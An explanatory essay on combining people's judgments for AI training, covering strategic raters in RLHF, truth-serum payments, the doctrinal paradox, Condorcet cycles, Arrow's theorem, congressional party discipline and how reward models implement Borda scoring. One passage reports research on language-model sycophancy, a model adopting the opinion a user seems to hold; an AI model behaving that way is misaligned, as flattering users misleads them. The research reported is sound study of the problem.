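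With more than two options, people may also abandon a favourite that they expect to lose. In *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019) had 520 people vote repeatedly among three candidates after seeing a poll. The researchers assigned each person's preferences, so they knew which candidate each person should favour. Of the voting theories they compared, the one that best predicted the votes weighed how much a person liked each candidate against that candidate's popularity in the poll. Earlier experiments of the same kind had found that some people always vote for their favourite, some compromise, and some vote for whoever leads the poll. A company that sees only the votes can't tell a compromise from a first choice.

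Averaging ratings creates an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the five members score a draft out of ten, and the company sends it if the average is at least 6. Their honest scores are 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5, which average 6.2. The member who gave it 5 can block the draft by giving it 0, which lowers the average to 5.2. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same thing can happen when developers train a system on several people's preferences. With one existing method, a single strategic rater could in the worst case make the system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, she does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

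Using the median would protect the company here, since the middle score is 6 whether the last member says 5 or 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea. They fit a separate scoring formula to each rater, take the median of each weight across raters, and choose cautiously where the data leave the scores uncertain. Under certain assumptions, including that the system can adjust the features of its behaviour independently, raters gain little by misreporting, and the result approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

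But the median would also stay at 6 if the last member's honest score were 0 because she thought the schedule could kill someone. A rule that exaggeration can't sway is also unmoved by some sincere alarm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove more generally that, without extra assumptions, any method that gives k raters no reason to misreport can achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or a fifth for a panel of five. Welfare here is the average of the members' utilities.

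Payments can also discourage exaggeration. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a standard idea from economics, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which a person whose report changes the outcome pays for the resulting loss to everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that such payments are often impractical. Paid raters may care less about steering the assistant than about keeping their jobs, and how the company pays them can also distort their answers.

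### Paying people to agree

When nobody can check an answer, an employer may be tempted to pay people for matching the majority. The cryptocurrency project UMA works roughly like this. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, passes disputed bets to the holders of UMA's token, who vote in secret on what happened. Those who vote with the minority lose money, which is meant to deter people from voting for answers that are obviously false.

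DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* describes a case where the truth wasn't obvious. The bet was on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit in June 2025. He came to a NATO summit that month in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers, which most media outlets covering the event called a suit. Those betting on "no" replied that the blazer was unusual, that he wore no tie, and that UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA's voters settled on "no".

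A token holder who thought Zelenskyy was wearing a suit, but expected most others to follow the May decision, would have lost money by voting "yes". She had a financial reason to vote as she expected the others to, even though the question was about his clothes. This doesn't show that anyone voted insincerely, and following an earlier ruling can be a good reason for a vote. Some critics suspect that large token holders could collude with people who have placed bets. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that token holders want an honest system because their tokens would be worthless without one. DL News also notes that UMA has resolved thousands of disputes without incident.

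It's impossible to tell from the votes who was sincere. *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (The Block, 2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "no" in another disputed bet, on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May 2026. The result would look the same whether those voters believed "no" was correct or only expected the others to vote "no".

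AI developers create a milder version of this incentive when they give less work to raters who disagree with their colleagues. Raters then have a reason to guess what the others will say, which raises agreement scores without making the ratings more accurate. Developers could instead check answers to questions of fact against cases that a pharmacist has already settled, and pay a flat fee for questions of preference, so that raters have no reason to hide unusual views.

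### Answers given without much thought

People also give answers they wouldn't stand by because they answer quickly. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested either the participant's own group or another. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, and more strongly when they were rushed. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

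The researchers then audited two of Facebook's algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends and learns from scrolling and clicking, which users described as fairly automatic. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from users' more deliberate decisions about whom to befriend. For each post, the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see it and compared the answer with where Facebook had ranked it.

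Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of a different religion (Hindu or Muslim) lower in India. In the United States, posts by same-race friends in the bottom quartile of users' preferences ranked almost as high as posts by different-race friends in the second quartile. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know.

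The audit is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiment, since the two algorithms differ in other ways and the researchers couldn't see how either worked. Participants may also have hidden their prejudices when they said what they wanted to see. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that any embarrassment about prejudice should also have affected their answers about new friends. Kleinberg and Mullainathan treat the audit as a real case of the inversion problem.

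Training can also spread a bias beyond the people who have it. If a few users are reluctant to click on some out-group posts, an algorithm that predicts clicks from the average for similar posts will lower its predictions for all such posts, including those in other users' feeds.

The company's panel may behave the same way when it has to rule on hundreds of drafts in an afternoon. The company could ask members to rule again on a sample of those drafts, without time pressure and without seeing their earlier rulings. If drafts in clumsy English do worse in the fast round than in the slow one, a model trained on the fast rulings will probably learn to mark down clumsy English, however good the advice is. The slower rulings are still behaviour, so they can't prove what a member wants.

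### Paying for surprising answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and loses points for a poor prediction. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score of someone who chooses answer k, in the version they used, as

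ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of people who chose answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is her own prediction for answer j.

Suppose 60% of a large group say "yes" to sending a draft, and everyone had predicted 75%. "No" received 40% when the group expected 25%, so it was more popular than expected even though it lost. The scores are:

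| | Said "yes" | Said "no" |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| For the prediction | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.28 | 0.42 |

The totals use unrounded figures. Everyone loses 0.05 for predicting 75% when the answer was 60%. Weighted by the number of people in each column, the totals add up to zero, so the people who said "yes" in effect lose points to those who said "no".

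The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone whose honest answer is "no" tends to expect more "no" answers than the rest of the group does. She therefore expects "no" to be more common than the group predicts, and expects to earn the most by answering honestly. In theory, honesty is each person's best strategy if the others are honest, the group is large and everyone starts from the same background beliefs. The basic version doesn't suit a panel of five, because one member's answer moves the result by 20 percentage points.

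Frank and colleagues tested the method on thousands of people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, participants flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. People in the ordinary group reported 43% tails, and those who could win a 50-cent bonus for a high truth-serum score reported 47%. A similar experiment with dice also produced more honest, though not fully honest, reports.

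These results give more support to telling people that their honesty affects their pay than to the formula itself. The researchers told participants that an algorithm could detect truth-telling, but didn't explain how it worked, and in the coin experiment nobody saw a score while answering. In the dice experiment, people who could see the scores were not significantly more honest than those who had only heard about the algorithm. The participants' predictions did fit the theory's main assumption, since people who reported more heads also expected more heads from others.

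A related method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a question about whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. It is west, but suppose only 30% of people know this. They realise that few others know, and predict that 15% will say "west". The other 70% predict that only 10% will. The average prediction is 11.5%, but 30% say "west", so the method correctly chooses it over the majority's answer.

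Rutchick and colleagues found smaller benefits when people predicted future events:

| Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer | FiveThirtyEight's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races in 2018 | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method did better among people who scored well on a test of football or politics. Its accuracy was 60.2% for football, against the majority's 59.0%, and 82.7% for the elections, against 79.6%. Those gains amount to two or three games or races. Nobody knows the result of a future game, so there may be no informed minority for the method to find.

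In *Whose data can we trust*, Radas and Prelec (2019) use predictions about others to decide whose answers to keep. They asked people whether they would buy a product and what share of others would, then kept the answers of those who predicted best. In three online experiments, the remaining answers were closer to what people actually bought. The method assumes that someone who understands the product will also know how others see it. This assumption is risky for a panel judging values. A member with unusual convictions may badly misjudge what her colleagues think, and the company would then discard her answers about her own values.

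*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies the truth serum to AI training, without human raters. The goal was to reduce sycophancy, a language model's tendency to adopt the opinion the user seems to hold. For each true-or-false question, the model produced a group of answers, each with a prediction of how the group would answer, and the training rewarded answers with high truth-serum scores. The share of answers that flipped under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A simpler scheme that rewarded rarer answers more and asked for no predictions also worked, so Mytsyk et al. conjecture that the extra reward for rarity is what matters. Every answer came from the same model, so the reward could draw out what that model already believed but couldn't add information about what people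 value.

With human raters, the truth serum could encourage a member to report her preference honestly, if she cares more about the bonus than about getting her way. It doesn't determine how the company should use the preferences. On a question like Reno's location, a surprisingly popular answer may reveal that a minority knows something. But suppose the question is whether to open with a few words of sympathy, and 60% say yes when everyone had predicted 75%. "No" is then surprisingly popular because people overestimated how many of the others wanted sympathy. If the company took "no" as the group's answer, it would overrule the 60% who wanted sympathy, even though their only mistake was about what the others wanted.

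## Recording a committee's decision and the reasons behind it

Even if every member answers the right question honestly, the company can lose much of what they think when it writes down the result. Suppose the company passes a draft only if it is both accurate and safe, and only three members review the sleeping-pill draft. Member 1 finds it accurate and safe. Member 2 finds it accurate but thinks it unsafe to give doses to someone who hasn't seen a doctor. Member 3 thinks the schedule is cautious enough to be safe but notices that the draft misstates how long the drug stays in the body.

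| | Accurate? | Safe? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members find the draft accurate and most find it safe, yet most refuse it, even though nobody has reasoned badly. This doctrinal paradox arises because members 1 and 2 find the draft accurate, members 1 and 3 find it safe, and only member 1 finds it both accurate and safe.

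### When the rule changes

If the company stores only the final ruling, the sleeping-pill draft goes into the training data as "refuse". So do two other drafts, one that every member finds inaccurate but harmless and one that every member finds accurate but dangerous. Suppose the company then builds a version of the assistant for pharmacists and decides that its drafts need only be accurate.

| Draft | Members who find it accurate | Members who find it safe | Stored ruling | Ruling on accuracy alone |
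|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping pill | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Refuse | Pass |
| Wrong but harmless | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Correct but dangerous | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Refuse | Pass |

A model that had learned the old rulings perfectly would refuse all three drafts and be wrong about two of them. More rulings of the same kind wouldn't help much. The model might learn that both errors and dangers lead to refusals, but the labels wouldn't show which refusals were about errors. If the company had kept the votes on accuracy, it could apply the new rule by counting them again. The recount would still be an estimate, since members might judge accuracy more strictly once it was the only test a draft had to pass.

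### From contract law to a theorem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges, in work published from 1986 onwards. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges accept each condition, but only one would hold the defendant liable.

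List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, argue that the difficulty can affect any group that has to answer connected questions, not just courts, even if the group answers them at different times. A political party might vote in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more spending on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes bear on the answer, whatever most members think of the cuts on their own. A review panel that publishes its rulings can constrain its later decisions in the same way.

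List and Pettit then ask whether a better voting rule could prevent this. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, such as "the draft is accurate" and "the draft is safe", along with the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true. They want the rule to meet these conditions:

- It works for every combination of views the members might hold, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent (universal domain).
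- It treats members alike, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions (anonymity).
- It treats claims alike, so the group's answer on each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim (systematicity).
- The group's own judgments are rational. It takes a position on every claim, never accepts a claim together with its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

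List and Pettit prove that no rule meets all of these conditions. The review panel's votes show why. If a rule treats all members alike and all claims alike, the group's decision on a claim can depend only on how many members accept it. Two members accept "accurate", two accept "safe", and two accept "not both", so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it rejects "not both" and so must accept "both", but "both" implies "accurate", which it has also rejected.

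The argument extends to any larger odd number of members. List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who rejects both, which raises all three counts by one. For an even number of members, they arrange a tie between "both" and "not both", so the group must accept both claims or neither. The argument does not depend on majority voting, and a rule requiring two-thirds support would fail too.

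A group can avoid inconsistent judgments by giving up one of the conditions. It could let a chair decide, but a model trained on the verdicts would then learn the chair's views. It could also rely on its members' disagreements following a simple pattern. Suppose the members can be ordered, say from the most permissive to the strictest, so that on every claim those who say yes are all at one end. Majority voting then always gives the same judgments as the middle member, and those are consistent. The three reviewers can't be ordered this way because members 2 and 3 object to different things.

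Another way to avoid inconsistency is to require more agreement. With k claims to decide, the group stays consistent if it accepts only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For "accurate", "safe" and "both", that means more than two-thirds, or at least four members of a panel of five. Under this rule, the group will sometimes have no position. That may correctly describe a divided panel, but a database that accepts only "pass" or "refuse" cannot record it.

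Replacing yes-or-no votes with numbers doesn't solve the problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which would make total output €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Averages have the same problem. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem that covers many such cases, so a panel that rates accuracy, safety and overall quality out of ten can end up with an overall rating that its other ratings don't support.

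### Voting on the conditions or on the result

The company could base the ruling on the panel's majority votes on accuracy and safety, which List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach. The sleeping-pill draft would then pass. Or it could count only the members' final votes, the conclusion-driven approach, in which case it would refuse the draft.

Voting on the conditions gives the panel a ruling that matches its stated reasons. It can also make the panel better at recognising good drafts. Suppose each of the three members has a 70% chance of being right about accuracy and a 70% chance of being right about safety, and all their errors are independent. The chances that a draft passes are then:

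| The draft is really | Votes on each condition decide | Final votes decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Accurate but unsafe | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Inaccurate and unsafe | 4.7% | 2.3% |

A member recognises a good draft as both accurate and safe only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the final votes reject more than half of the good drafts. Enlarging the panel makes this worse, and with enough members the final votes would reject almost every good draft, while votes on each condition would pass almost all of them.

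But votes on the conditions let more bad drafts through. Any majority that finds a draft both accurate and safe is also a majority on each condition, so under this rule votes on the conditions approve every draft that final votes would, and sometimes others. A company that fears one dangerous answer more than several needless refusals may therefore prefer to count final votes, even though the panel will sometimes be unable to explain its refusals.

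List and Pettit also describe a case where voting on the conditions produces a result that nobody wants. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would give it up only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition passes two to one, but all three oppose giving up the rise. If the votes on the conditions settle the matter, they lose the rise anyway. A model trained on that decision would learn that the employees wanted the device more than the money.

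The group also has to agree on which questions count as conditions. A panel might take accuracy and safety as basic, or it might first ask whether a responsible pharmacist would send the draft and work back from there. List and Pettit point out that one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. Dietrich and List recommend the premise-driven approach mainly where everyone can tell which variables depend on which, and they warn that this may be unclear in systems as interconnected as the climate or the economy.

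Members who care about the outcome may also misreport their views on the conditions. If the votes on each condition decide the outcome, member 2 can't stop the sleeping-pill draft by calling it unsafe, because the other two disagree. She can stop it by calling it inaccurate as well, since only member 1 would then support it on accuracy. The company would get a false record of her view on accuracy, and would repeat the error when it reused those votes for the pharmacists' assistant. Dietrich and List prove that for connected questions like these, no rule can remove every such opportunity while treating members and rival positions evenly and always giving consistent results. They add that members may still vote truthfully, either because they don't know how the others will vote or because they care about telling the truth.

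The choice between the two procedures depends partly on what the verdict is meant to represent. If accuracy and safety are matters of fact, there is a good case for pooling the members' judgments on each. If the verdict is meant to show what the members want the company to do, their final votes are better evidence. A company that stores both sets of votes can switch procedures later.

### The order of the votes

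Majorities can also contradict one another when members compare drafts. Suppose the panel has three possible replies about the sleeping pill. Reply A gives the schedule of doses, reply B gives general advice to cut down slowly, and reply C only tells the user to see a doctor. Member 1 wants people to have the information and ranks them A, B, C. Member 2 is afraid of exact doses and ranks them B, C, A. Member 3 wants a doctor involved but thinks vague advice is the most dangerous, because people will guess at the doses, and ranks them C, A, B.

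Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and every reply loses to some other reply by two votes to one. If the chair puts two replies to a vote and then sets the winner against the remaining one, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
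| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Whichever reply the chair holds back until the end wins. If the chair always starts with A against B, replies like C will win every time, and a model trained on the outcomes will correctly predict that this panel chooses replies that send people to a doctor. Someone reading the model's scores might conclude that the panel thinks these replies are the best. If a new chair started with C against A, the same three people with the same opinions would choose a different winner.

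Recording the vote at each stage helps, but not if members look ahead. Under the first order, member 1 can see that voting for A will lead to C, the reply she likes least. If she votes for B instead, B beats A and then beats C. The record would then wrongly show that she prefers B to A. To find out what she prefers, the company would have to ask for her full ranking separately, preferably before she knew the order of the votes.

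### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. His theorem covers rules that turn any combination of members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. Arrow required that the group prefer A to B if every member does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how members rank those two, so that adding or dropping C can't reverse it. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one member's preferences always prevail, meet these conditions.

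Arrow's theorem is similar to List and Pettit's. One way to connect them is to treat "A is better than B" as a claim that the group can accept or reject, which makes a cycle an inconsistent set of claims. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes how Dietrich and List later used this kind of approach to prove a more general result that covers Arrow's setting. The paper also extends the work to judgments about what is necessary or possible.

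Groups can have preferences for a model to learn despite Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that must work for every combination of rankings. A particular panel may never produce a combination that causes a problem. If all three members rank A first, the panel prefers A on any sensible account. Majority voting also avoids cycles when members differ on a single scale, for instance if each has an ideal level of caution and likes replies less the further they are from it.

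The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but rankings. If the company knew how strongly each member felt, and could compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, it could add up the strengths and rank the replies without a cycle. That information is hard to get, and pairwise votes don't contain it. The members' individual preferences are real even when the majority votes form a cycle, but there may be no single ranking that counts as the group's own regardless of how those preferences are combined. A reward model gives each reply one score, so it can't represent a cycle, and fitting it to the votes replaces any cycle with a ranking.

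### Agreement, bargains and pressure

Members' votes can also reflect their obligations to one another. Suppose member 2 cares most about medical drafts and member 3 about political ones, and each agrees to vote with the other on the subject she herself cares about less. The record will show them voting the same way on both subjects, as it would if they really agreed or if a senior colleague had made clear how she expected them to vote.

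Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades, because members of a party in the US Congress usually vote together. Krehbiel (1993), in *Where's the Party?*, pointed out that people with similar opinions may join the same party and vote alike without any pressure. He therefore defined party behaviour as behaviour independent of preferences. After accounting for members' preferences, he rarely found it in committee appointments in the Congress of 1985–86. Krehbiel (2000), in *Party discipline and measures of partisanship*, showed that a widely used party-voting score can't be used to distinguish disciplined voting from its opposite. The score can make parties look strongest when their members agree most, which is when leaders have least need to pressure anyone.

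Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, proposed a way to separate party influence from members' own positions. They reasoned that party leaders wouldn't waste effort on votes whose result was never in doubt. In the version published in 2000, they estimated each member's left-right position using only votes where the winning side got more than 65%. They then tested, for each close vote, whether knowing a member's party improved the prediction made from her position. If it did, they took this as a sign of party influence. They found strong evidence of party pressure in both chambers in almost every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the decades after the Second World War, it appeared especially often in the House on procedural votes, and on subjects such as taxes and the national debt.

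McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, objected that the method relies on one-sided votes, which reveal too little about moderates because they mostly vote with everyone else. Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, replied that voting is random enough for moderates to join the extremists on some one-sided votes, which gives the method the variation it needs. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal also tried a different method. They tested whether giving each party its own dividing line between yes and no voters explained votes better than a single line, and found that the second line helped very little. But members who switched parties moved to a different position on the scale, so party membership may account for some of what looks like personal opinion.

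Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, found a different weakness in Snyder and Groseclose's method, which fits a straight line to the relation between a member's position and her chance of voting with the right. If that relation is really an S-shaped curve, the line will be too high for most Democrats and too low for most Republicans. Adding a member's party then improves the prediction just by correcting the line. When Cox and Poole simulated 500 votes in a legislature without party pressure, the method still detected party influence in 209 of them, or 42%. How serious this problem is depends on the form of the randomness in real votes, because the straight line would be correct under a different assumption about it.

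Cox and Poole tested whether the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans voting yes was larger or smaller than the members' positions would predict. In the House of 1977–78, they found party effects in 28% of close votes, half the share Snyder and Groseclose had found. They still found evidence of party influence in all but one House since 1877. But their test can detect only changes in pressure. If a party presses its members equally hard on every vote, the pressure becomes part of each member's estimated position and looks like conviction.

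Other researchers have looked for a record of what members thought before the pressure began. In a whip count, party leaders in the House privately ask their members how they intend to vote on an important bill. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2018), in *Unbundling Polarization*, compared these answers with the later public votes for 1977 to 1986. They estimate that party discipline accounted for about 40% of the distance between the parties in voting. The parties' typical members were, by their estimate, only about 60% as far apart in their own views as a standard measure based on public votes suggests.

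The estimate assumes that members were fairly honest with their leaders. Canen and colleagues argue that members deal with the same leaders too often to get away with lying, and that leaders wouldn't bother with the counts if the answers were useless. A member who hoped for a favour might still have pretended to be undecided. A voting record also omits issues that never reached a vote. Using their model, Canen and colleagues estimate that this happened to about nine of every 100 issues the majority party could have taken up, seven because the leaders didn't think them worth pursuing and two because a whip count went badly.

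A member's years of voting with the party can fail to show whether they will turn against its leader. Ramey (2026), in *Measuring party loyalty*, notes that 25 House Republicans voted against their own leader, John Boehner, in 2015. Twenty-three of them had party-unity scores at least as high as those of the members who supported him.

### Panels of language models

Developers now often use several language models as a panel of judges, and some have started to record more than the verdict. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) describes a system in which the judges vote on one criterion at a time. A criterion passes if more than half of the judges accept it. The system then adds up the weights of the passing criteria and compares the total with a threshold. It stores which criteria passed and where the judges disagreed.

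This procedure is premise-driven and has the same weakness. If three judges voted as the three reviewers did, and accuracy and safety each had a weight of one-half, the sleeping-pill draft would get full marks even though two of the judges had found a fatal fault in it. Someone could discover this from the stored votes. But because the judges don't give overall verdicts, nobody could check whether their verdicts would have followed from their answers on the criteria.

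*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) recommends recording how, and how often, the advisers' votes split, as well as the majority's accuracy. Even among competent, independent advisers, unanimity becomes rarer as the panel grows, so a split doesn't necessarily mean something has gone wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because language models often share training data and make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that majority voting can then do worse than a method that accounts for the dependence between models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) checks the models' reasoning at the points where they diverge, which requires keeping the reasoning as well as the answers.

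These systems are mostly designed to give a correct answer to a single question. Dietrich and List mention combining several AI agents' inputs as one use for judgment aggregation, but research applying the List–Pettit theorem directly to language models is still hard to find.

### A record the company can use again

For a human panel, the company could ask each member for her votes and reasons in private before any discussion, as party leaders do in a whip count, and take the official vote afterwards. If her vote changes, she may have given in to a colleague or learned something from one, so the form should ask her why. The record for the sleeping-pill draft might look like this:

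| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Pass only if accurate and safe; final votes decide |
| Votes on accuracy | Members 1 and 2 yes, member 3 no |
| Votes on safety | Members 1 and 3 yes, member 2 no |
| Final votes | One to pass, two to refuse, both before and after discussion |
| Agenda | Reply A considered alone; B and C not offered |
| Dissent | Member 1 would send the draft because people need the information |
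| Reasons for refusing | Member 2: the user hasn't seen a doctor. Member 3: the draft misstates how long the drug stays in the body |

Colleagues and managers shouldn't be able to see who cast which vote, or the record could put pressure on members. The company still needs to link each member's answers under a code, because it can't tell from the totals alone whether the same person objected on both grounds. Filling in the form takes longer than clicking "refuse", so the company might use it only for a random sample of drafts and for drafts that split the panel.

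Written reasons aren't always the real ones, but the company can test some of them. It could correct the statement about how long the drug stays in the body and send the draft back. If member 3 then approves it, the ruling becomes two to one in favour. If she refuses it again, her objection was probably about something else.

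## Fitting one score to members who disagree

Once the company has recorded the members' choices, it can fit a reward model that gives each draft a single score. When members disagree, fitting that score amounts to applying an aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks options exactly as the Borda rule does.

Suppose the company enlarges its panel to 100 members and asks them to compare the three replies about the sleeping pill: the schedule of doses (A), general advice to cut down slowly (B) and advice to see a doctor (C). Sixty members rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. Each row of the table shows what share of members prefer that reply to each of the others:

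| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Reply C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Most members prefer reply A to B, and most prefer A to C. An option's Borda score is the average share of members who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. B has the highest Borda score because every member prefers it to C, so a reward model fitted to these choices will rank B first.

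### Why the fit follows the average

The proof has three steps. In it, r(y) is the score of option y, p(y, z) is the share of members who prefer y to z, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a member prefers an option to one whose score is lower by d.

1. The average penalty for the pair y and z is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)), where d = r(y) − r(z). Raising r(y) slightly changes this penalty at the rate σ(d) − p, which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
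2. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can lower the total penalty, so these differences must cancel out over all the options z. The average win rate that the model predicts for y therefore equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. The model predicts that an option with score t will have an average win rate of f(t), the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all z. The function f is the same for every option and always rises with t, so an option with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

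Each average has to include the option's comparison with itself, counted as a tie, for f to be the same function for every option. Including this tie doesn't affect the order of the options if the company draws them all equally often.

The equation in step 2 is old. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work on paired comparisons preceded Bradley and Terry's by more than twenty years. In the example, it gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply these predictions:

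| Choice | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every reply's average right but still mispredicts whether the majority prefers A or B. If the company used it to guess a random member's choice on a random pair, it would be right 67% of the time, compared with 73% for scores that ranked the replies A, B, C. The fit minimises the penalty, which depends on how confident each prediction is as well as on whether it is right, so it doesn't choose those scores. When members disagree, the standard fit can therefore predict the panel's verdicts less accurately than other scores would, whether or not those verdicts express what members want.

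The theorem assumes that the company knows the exact share of members on each side of every pair, that each option's score can be set independently, and that the best scores are finite. In practice, training data contain a few choices on a small fraction of the possible pairs, and a reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters.

There is a case for putting B first, since no member ranks it last, while forty rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable over options that a narrower majority prefers. Critics reply that the rule rewards bland options, and general advice to cut down slowly may be one of them.

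### Keeping only the majority's choice

Many developers ask several people about each pair and train on the majority label, which records only the option most of them chose. In the example, the labels would record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Reply A then has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the fitted score puts A first. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

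Majority labels break one of the theorem's assumptions because they make every contest look unanimous. The model can always lower its training loss by moving the scores further apart, so no finite scores are best. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty for large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the ranking then still follows the average win rate, calculated from whatever labels the developers used.

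The same 100 people can therefore produce different winners depending on how the company collects and stores their choices. If it sends each comparison to one randomly chosen member and collects enough answers, B comes first. If it sends each comparison to everyone and stores the majority's choice, A comes first. Choosing between these methods changes the voting rule, though an engineer might treat it as a decision about cleaning up noisy data.

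### Context the model doesn't have

Siththaranjan and his co-authors describe a company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers which answers they find more helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. The trained assistant therefore mentions the grant less often, which makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money to go to college.

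The customers' incomes affect their choices but aren't part of the model's input. Siththaranjan et al. call such information hidden context. It includes who made a choice, what that person knew, which standard they applied and any lapse of attention. The model has to give one score to an answer that some people need and others find tiresome, and under ideal conditions it does so by the Borda rule.

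If hidden context shifts people's opinions of every option by random amounts, independently and with the same distribution for each option, then under mild conditions the fitted score still ranks options by their average utility, or how much each is worth to people on average. But the distributions usually differ, because people disagree more about some options than about others.

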